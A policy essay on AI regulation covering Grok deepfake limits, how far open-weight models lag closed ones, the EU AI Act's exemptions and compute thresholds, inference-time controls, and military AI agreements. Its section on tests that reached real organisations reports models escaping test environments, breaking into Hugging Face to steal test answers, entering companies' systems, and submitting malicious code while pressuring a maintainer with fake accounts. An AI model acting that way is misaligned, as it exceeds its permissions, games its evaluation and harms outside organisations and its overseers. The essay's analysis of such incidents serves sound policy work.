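X's announcement also did not quite match what users found. The Washington Times (2026) reported that free users could still edit images the following afternoon, so a list of safeguards compiled from company announcements would have recorded this one at least a day too early. The geoblock covered Grok on X, and TechSpot noted that an earlier round of limits had left Grok's separate app unchanged.

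By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation the same day as the new restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) quotes him urging xAI to take immediate action.

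The pressure very probably caused the change, since X had shown little interest in making it earlier. But so many governments and members of the public objected within a few days that it's impossible to tell whether any one of them was decisive.

The formal cases moved much more slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. The European Commission also had a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and in December Vergnolle was still calling that case a test of whether Europe can enforce the rules it already has. Meanwhile, in September, Ofcom (2026) gave platforms a few weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December.

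If X still follows its January terms, each new law of this kind should extend the geoblock without anyone having to negotiate with the company. The number of countries with such a law matters in this case, because each law adds protection in its own territory. We would expect this from a filter, which a company can easily switch on in one country and off in the next.

X's geoblock depends on where the user is, but the person in the picture may live somewhere else. Suppose users in Britain make 60% of such images of British women. A geoblock limited to Britain can stop at most that 60%, and people in Britain can still see the rest. A worldwide block, like the one X announced for editing, doesn't have this gap.

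### How far behind open-weight models are

A government that regulates a closed service also has to consider how soon users will be able to download an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

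That lag depends heavily on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Four other leading open-weight models released since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry gives Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

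| Estimate | Ability measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The higher one comes from simulated company networks, which a model has to attack in many steps without help. AISI trusts the higher figure less because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its own tests the lag had shortened. Epoch AI's later estimate doesn't show that the lag grew again, since the two organisations used different tests and models.

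A capability may also cost less to use once people can download a model that has it. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had caught up with it.

Raschka's figures also help show which governments could lengthen the lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States had banned open-weight releases, Kimi would still have been available and the lag would still have been 93 days. If China had banned them instead, the lag could have grown by about twelve weeks, to 177 days, or by less if a third country had a better model than Ergo. On this measure, an American ban would lengthen the lag only if China had already imposed one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban on open models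 during the summer and decided against it.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

Nobody can monitor a private copy of a model, so a developer that wants a safeguard to remain in every copy has to build it into the weights before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice exercises it later used to improve the model, while keeping general programming in both.

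*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose 47.7 points over the previous version, instead of the 57.2 it would have risen without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill presumably supplied much of the rest, and no developer is likely to remove that, because it is what most customers want.

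DeepSeek's score is the more serious problem. Anyone who wanted the open-weight model best at this kind of attack already had a better option than Kimi, so Moonshot's restraint may have made little difference. Moonshot's choice would have mattered more if DeepSeek had also shown restraint, or if Moonshot had released the 90.5% version and taken the lead.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, so it permits more each time the best closed models improve. Moonshot could stay within it and still release weights with any cyber capability that other companies had offered only through a hosted service a few months earlier.

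A government could set a fixed limit instead. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to search for software flaws. The draft rules were still open for comment when Moonshot announced its model. It isn't clear whether the final rules would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. If they did, they would apply in China, the country whose participation currently makes the most difference.

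### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new model can help attackers break into computers, and a government makes every closed service screen its customers. Attackers who fail the screening have to wait until they can download a model of similar ability. For cybersecurity, the estimated wait is roughly four to seven months. Unless something stops the open release, the rule only delays their access.

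The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. In a hypothetical example, attackers using the new ability cause 10 units of harm a month until defenders repair the weaknesses it exploits, and none after that. The rule stops 80% of that harm for six months. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears, and the rule stops nothing.

| Time defenders need | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Reduction |
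|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 12 | 80% |
| 12 months | 120 | 72 | 40% |
| Never (counted over 24 months) | 240 | 192 | 20% |

The rule prevents 48 units of harm in every case. That is most of the harm that would have occurred without the rule if defenders finish before the open-weight model arrives, but a small and shrinking share if they can never finish. Delay is therefore more useful against software flaws, which engineers can fix, than against sexual images of real people, because no fix can stop a model from copying someone's face.

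The example also assumes that defenders have the new model while attackers don't. A rule that kept the model from everyone would waste much of the delay it created. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders this advantage by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations. The model could carry out sophisticated attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, an open-weight model with similar abilities was available.

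This is the best evidence that a few months can be useful, but it comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if people think restricted release works. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until the fix is on users' machines. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update had reached users, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore also need time to get fixes installed, which takes days or weeks and may take years for hospitals and factories with old equipment.

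In June, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody could any longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). This was right as a forecast. But the best open-weight model AISI had tested by then matched closed models from the previous November and February, which were weaker than Mythos Preview, so defenders still had some of their head start.

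Each new closed model can also renew the defenders' head start. If defenders always get the new model first, attackers are always working with abilities that defenders have had for months. This helps defenders, but only if they keep up indefinitely and the lag stays about as long as it is now. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In that case, defenders could begin before a model's public release, if the developer let them.

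### Controls that one government can impose

Most government rules on advanced models apply to training. The EU's law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but sets no similar threshold for the computing power used to run it. *Beyond Training* lists twenty controls that could apply during inference, when a model is answering requests, and divides them into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

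Monitoring means keeping records of who uses a model and looking for signs of misuse. Verification means checking a provider's claims, for example that it is running the model regulators approved. Enforcement means refusing a request or stopping the service. Fifteen of the twenty controls already have working technology at a major provider. That is encouraging, but a regulator would also need assurance that the technology works well enough against someone trying to get round it.

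A government acting alone can impose many of these controls on the developers it has authority over, and on cloud companies, which run other firms' models as well as their own. Suppose 100 people have harmful plans: 60 use closed services from country A's developers, 25 use open-weight models on A's cloud platforms, and 15 run a model on their own machines or on a foreign platform. A rule on developers covers the first 60. Extending it to cloud platforms raises the total to 85, though it will fall if some of those people switch to their own machines or foreign platforms.

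Customers are harder to check when they send requests to a model than when they train one. A developer training a large model is easy to identify and has a contract lasting months, whereas a service that answers requests may receive millions of short ones, many from other programs. Reading those requests also intrudes on the privacy of the people who send them, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

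A government can't easily check what happens on a provider's machines abroad. If country C wants proof that a service based in country A is running an approved model, it needs a certifier in A that it trusts. *Beyond Training* argues that shared certification and mutual recognition require an agreement between governments, much as bank regulators depend on one another to apply a capital buffer abroad.

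The ratings assume a provider that cooperates and a user with low or moderate skill. None of the twenty controls is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Controls built into an open-weight model are also unreliable once users can modify it, though a platform's own checks can still work for people who use the model there. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the controls, agreed on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

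### Does harm collect where enforcement is weak?

The operators of AI-assisted fraud may prefer countries where the police are unlikely to arrest them, much as hidden money gathered in tax havens. But they look for victims wherever people have savings and an internet connection, and many of those victims live in countries with strong regulators.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 2026) reported that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been viewed billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered images to make public figures appear to recommend an investment. The advertisements reached EU residents even though the EU has some of the world's strictest rules for platforms and for AI.

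The announcement doesn't total the money people lost or separate AI-made advertisements from the rest. It also doesn't give the operators' locations, which is unsurprising because the Commission complains, among other things, that Meta lacks effective ways to know who is behind an advertisement. Meta can still contest the findings.

Bengio and colleagues report that scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how serious they are remain limited. Without such data for each country, nobody can compare the rate of AI-assisted fraud under strong and weak enforcement.

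Police reports alone would be a poor substitute. If victims report half of 1,000 frauds in a country with good enforcement and a tenth of 2,000 in a country with weak enforcement, police statistics show 500 for the first and 200 for the second. The second country looks safer although it has twice as much fraud. A useful data set would record the victim's country, the operator's country where investigators can establish it, the loss, and whether AI played any part. Banks could supply some of this, since they see payments that victims never report to the police.

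A government can act at the decision points close to the victim even if it doesn't know where the operators are. The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers and share warning signs with banks, and it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it confirms the breach. A check on advertisers applies whichever model made the advertisement, including open-weight models, just as a cap on mortgages applies whichever bank makes the loan. It can't help when an attack never passes through a platform or a bank, as when someone breaks directly into a hospital's computers.

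## What AI laws exempt inside regulated countries

Laws can leave gaps even in countries that regulate AI, because they exempt certain activities, such as research, and set thresholds below which some duties don't apply. Some break-ins begin inside a regulated company. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The European Union has a law on advanced models, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers such tests.

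In the net-effect formula, an exemption lowers coverage from the day the law takes effect. It can also cause a kind of leakage within the country if companies rearrange their work to fit the exemption.

### Who the EU's AI Act covers

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is one or more models together with the software, tools and permissions that let people use them. Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. For systems, it also covers organisations in the EU that use them, and foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

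A company can place a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering a model through a cloud service, a chatbot or a public repository. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for Europeans to download, as part of its business, therefore comes under the Act even if it charges nothing. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU, though the EU can't easily enforce this against a company with no presence there.

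The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only designs proteins would not qualify, however much computing power its developer used.

### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 contains three exclusions that matter for civilian AI. (A fourth removes systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.)

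| Exclusion | What falls outside the Act | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Systems and models that someone built and put into service only for scientific research and development | Anything with a second purpose |
| Work before release | Research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service | Testing in real-world conditions |
| Open-source systems | Systems under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties |

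The research exclusion is narrower than it sounds. Under Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, the Act still applies to any other system that researchers use, so a commercial chatbot doesn't become exempt because biologists use it.

The open-source exclusion applies to AI systems. A separate article exempts developers of open-weight general-purpose models from only some documentation duties. This exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models probably don't qualify for either.

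### Using a model before releasing it

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Whether the EU AI Act covers such a period is an open question. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models.

The case for coverage is strongest for AI systems. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service, and it defines that to include supply "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in Dublin a new coding agent seems to be covered. A developer whose staff in California send the agent's results to colleagues in Dublin might be covered too, because those colleagues would be using its output in the EU.

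It is harder to show that the Act covers general-purpose models. The Act applies to them only once a company places them on the market, and its definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before that. A developer can therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it has never offered to anyone. Pistillo answers that, under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put the system into service. Developers usually do this with models they use internally, because a model without tools or permissions can't do much.

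This answer has two weaknesses. First, a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Second, Recital 97 also exempts a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes much the same distinction. A model that handles a company's customer complaints would be covered. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that helps researchers design the next model, which is one of the internal uses that most worries safety researchers.

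A developer might also call that work scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which counts research as scientific only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or improve a production process is a separate category. By analogy, training a model in a laboratory to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research. Using AI to improve the next commercial model would not be, and the Act would apply once that AI was in service. The distinction is sensible, but the AI Act does not require courts to adopt it.

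All these arguments depend on some link to the EU. If a developer keeps a model, its users and their results in California, the Act probably doesn't apply, even if the model could cause harm in Europe. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts whatever they keep in-house. That is good advice for a company, but a regulator would want a firmer rule. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

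### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI meant to keep its models in a closed test environment. The Next Web reported that two of them reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

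Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

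Government testers have had the same trouble. The UK AI Security Institute described one of its July tests in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so the model didn't have to escape from anything.

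All four accounts come from the organisations that made the models or ran the tests, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. They do show that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. The people running the test are best placed to prevent that, and a law that exempts testing gives them no new reason to be careful.

### Whether the exemption protects the developers

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give evaluators technical access to a model and how a company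 can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

The Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, among other subjects.

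People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January. No decision had come by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as saying it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exclusion for testing before a model is on the market or in service, because both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers have questioned the Commission's jurisdiction for this reason.

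The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this part of the Act seems to be written for planned trials. It defines a "subject", for example, as a person who participates in such testing. An accidental escape doesn't fit that description well, though the Commission could argue that a model inside Hugging Face's servers was plainly in the real world.

A better reply relies on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Pistillo notes that for models the Act already covers, this duty applies throughout the model's life, including development before release. Poor containment during a test could then be a failure of risk assessment, which is how Bloomberg's sources described the possible case. The argument is strong for a model that OpenAI was already offering in the EU, or later offered there. It is weaker for the internal-only research model, unless the Commission can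 show that OpenAI had put it into service or was using it for something essential to a product.

The outcome could therefore depend on what each model did. If the Commission lost on the research model, developers would learn that their least-known models were also their least regulated. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) see a similar problem with reporting. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, they conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

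### Two equally capable models

Even a model that is clearly on the market may be exempt from the strictest duties if its training used less computation than the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2025), the developer of a model that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its test results, its reach in the EU market and other criteria.

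To see how a training-compute line can separate similar models, take two invented ones. A common approximation for the first and largest phase of training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Both models train on 10 trillion of them. Model A has 200 billion parameters and model B has 100 billion, so

A: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

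B: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 0.6 × 10^25

B's developer then trains B on many practice problems and rewards correct answers, which takes another 0.15 × 10^25 operations. It also lets B use 10,000 tokens to work through each question before answering, whereas A uses 1,000. With both changes, B solves 70% of the tasks in a hacking test, the same as A.

B's total is 0.75 × 10^25, below the threshold. A's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. B's developer has only the ordinary duties, which Nemko Digital, a certification company, lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

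Counting the operations B uses to answer questions would make little difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15 operations. After a billion answers, B's total would be 0.95 × 10^25, still below the threshold.

The Commission could still designate B, but it would first have to learn how capable B is. B's developer is not required to run the systemic-risk tests that would reveal this.

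### Why the lines are getting weaker

A compute threshold has advantages. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they know before training ends whether they will cross it. For several years, bigger training runs also produced better models fairly predictably. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says this pattern let regulators concentrate on a few rich companies and leave everyone else alone.

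The pattern began to weaken in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which had a threshold of 10^26 operations. A few months later, the next small version, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

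The case against compute thresholds doesn't depend on Caputo's suggestion that the era of scaling might be ending, which was made when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs. Even if larger runs keep producing better models, other methods can improve smaller ones, and a threshold will then miss some of those.

Outsiders can also improve a model after its release by training it further or connecting it to better tools. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

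Training is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed run that it restarted halfway. A model that keeps learning from its users would never finish training. If two governments answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the line in one place and below it in the other. A developer near the line would have a reason to choose the most convenient method of counting.

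As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission may change the threshold, but raising it to exclude old models would also exempt more models like B.

A revenue threshold avoids the counting problem, because companies already have audited accounts. The global minimum tax uses one, and some American states apply the same idea to AI developers. But revenue doesn't measure what a company's models can do. A well-funded laboratory that had built a powerful model and sold nothing would be exempt, even though it would be using the model internally, where outsiders know least. A supermarket chain with billions in sales would be covered if it trained a model to predict demand for milk, unless the law also set criteria for the model itself.

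### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to large developers as companies. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research, or on computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. The proposal would keep rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role.

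The table compares a hypothetical spending threshold of $1 billion a year with the EU's compute threshold. The first three developers have equally capable models.

| Developer | Annual AI research spending | Above 10^25 operations? | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with model A | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Large company with model B | $5 billion | No | Yes |
| Small firm with a model like B | $200 million | No | No |
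| Small firm with an old, weaker, but large model | $200 million | Yes | No |

The spending threshold does better in the second and fourth rows. It also suits risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the two Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, theft of secret methods and sabotage by a company's own staff. A law with this threshold could also cover internal use and testing, since its duties would begin with the company's spending rather than a release.

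The obvious objection to the third row is that a small firm can have a model as capable as a large one's and have no obligations. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, they counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and reaching it cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But Caputo expected many more companies to produce frontier models if progress came to depend less on enormous training runs. Within a year of o1's release, Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and most other leading developers had adopted its approach.

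How much the third row matters depends on the harm. One small firm adds little to the total risk of accidents, but it could be enough for an attacker who needs only one supplier.

A government could deal with this by adding a power to designate any firm whose model passes a set level in capability tests, much as the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Somebody would still have to test the small firm's model. The threshold would also have to apply to the whole corporate group, as with bank lending, or a company could divide its research among subsidiaries to stay under it.

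### Staying within the letter of the Act

Companies can also change what they do, or how they describe it, to qualify for lighter treatment. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) classified the ways companies might do this under the AI Act. They looked for behaviour that obeys the Act's wording but defeats its purpose and saves the company money.

They sorted these strategies by how much of the Act a company avoids. The first group takes a product out of the Act's scope altogether. A company might put a person between the AI and the final decision, then argue that the product has no autonomy and so isn't an AI system. But if the person accepts nearly everything the AI recommends, the risk hardly changes. A company might also try to distance its product from the EU market.

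The second group exploits exemptions, such as those for research and open-source work. Japan set a precedent by killing about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules.

In the third group, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with fewer duties. Chrysler once designed a car with dimensions that let it count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

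Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI products and add as much as 17% to development costs. The most serious violations of the Act carry penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Together, these costs and penalties give companies a good reason to look for lawful ways to avoid the Act's requirements.

The study lists plausible avoidance strategies but does not measure how often companies use them. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little evidence of avoidance under the Act at the time, and they relied mostly on precedents from other fields. Some of those precedents are encouraging for regulators. Several defendants in American patent cases claimed that their profitable activities were experiments, and the courts rejected the argument. The wording of an exemption matters less if judges look at what a company actually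 does.

### The case for exemptions

A law with no exemptions would cover more activity but might make people less safe. Much research on dangerous AI behaviour requires first producing that behaviour in a model small enough to study safely. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers, even in the United States, already risk having to follow the full rules whenever their work falls outside the research exceptions. A university group without a legal department may drop a useful project because it can't tell whether the project is exempt.

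Compliance costs are also a much bigger burden for small firms. A bill of €400,000 is 20% of a €2 million budget but 0.02% of a €2 billion one. If small firms gave up, large developers would have fewer competitors, and the public might be no safer, because most small firms build nothing dangerous.

Regulators have limited time too. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. If a careful evaluation of one model takes four people three months, 40 people could complete 40 evaluations a year. They could examine every model twice a year if the threshold covered 20 models, but only a tenth of the models if it covered 400, and they might then spend most of their time on models that pose little risk.

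These are good reasons to exempt small projects and contained experiments, but much weaker reasons to exempt frontier developers' tests of their most capable models, since those developers can afford to comply and there are few of them to supervise. The chemicals rule that Pistillo cites suggests one way to separate the two, because it makes the exemption depend on controlled conditions. An AI law could likewise exempt testing only while the developer keeps the model away from outside systems, and require a report as soon as containment fails. If every report led to a fine, developers might test less or hide their failures. A regulator could reduce that danger by fining only developers that were careless about containment or failed to report.

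## Military AI and agreements that leading powers do not join

An army in the European Union can use an AI system to choose bombing targets without following the AI Act. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. One reason, given in Recital 24, is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member country.

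The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells a military image-recognition system to a city police force for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The Act also applies to products sold for both civilian and military purposes. The exclusion mentions systems but not general-purpose models. If a defence ministry builds a targeting tool on a model that European businesses can also buy, the developer seems to keep its duties for the model, but nobody has to assess the tool under the Act.

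The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these still respect international law and human rights obligations. The United States and Israel are therefore signatories, but the treaty places no new limits on their armed forces.

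### What still applies to armed forces

The law of armed conflict applies whatever weapon a commander uses. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. People still bear these duties when software proposes the target. But the duties depend on judgements about each attack, which outsiders can rarely check without the attacker's records.

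Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to decide, before using a new weapon, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each government judges its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. AI makes these reviews harder because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed.

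Some countries have more specific internal rules. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the department can grant waivers or rewrite it without congressional approval.

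The last safeguard is the AI company's contract with the government, which may forbid some uses. It is the only one of these rules that someone outside the government can enforce directly, because the company can refuse to provide the service.

### Three summits and an American declaration

Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on principles for military AI at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the resulting texts is legally binding. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first one in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts did not invite Russia. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second text in Seoul in September 2024. India endorsed neither text.

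The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a list of 20 principles. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. The signatories included Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany, but not the United States or China.

The process lost more than the fall from 60 signatories to 35 suggests. The United States and China, which did not sign, have about 82% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and account for almost half of its military spending, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figures for 2024. Neither figure directly measures military AI, but together they suggest that most of the capability was outside the agreement. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which each government is afraid to accept limits that its adversaries don't.

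The United States had also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It asks governments to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not.

The American declaration included the world's largest military but called for little that the military wasn't already doing. The United States had a policy on weapons reviews and a directive on autonomous weapons before it wrote the declaration, so q in the net-effect formula was high for the most important member. The declaration may have had more effect in countries without such policies, but those countries generally have less military AI.

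### What the United Nations votes recorded

Many more countries support UN General Assembly resolutions on these subjects. The resolutions are not binding, but governments have to vote in public, so each one's position is on record. The 2023 figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the totals for the following year, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre names the countries that opposed the resolution or abstained. The figures for the broader resolution on military AI come from Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

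| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | How leading powers voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia and India against; China and Israel abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia against; China, India, Israel and Ukraine abstained |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia and Israel against |

(The 2024 vote was in the full Assembly and the other two were in its disarmament committee, so small differences between the totals mean little.)

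The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but against the 2025 resolution. Its delegation warned in 2025 of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The United States cast one of 176 votes, but it accounts for 37% of the world's military spending.

Support also fell when a resolution asked for something more specific. On the same day in November 2025, the committee voted on a resolution about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, which called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the weapons' use. Klare reports that 115 countries voted for it, 8 voted against, including the United States, and 44 abstained.

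Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has been fairly steady. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, counted 156 votes in favor in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025) and 163 in October 2026. The 2025 resolution asked governments to finish preparing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", so a government could vote for it without accepting any limit on its weapons.

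### How the November 2026 talks ended

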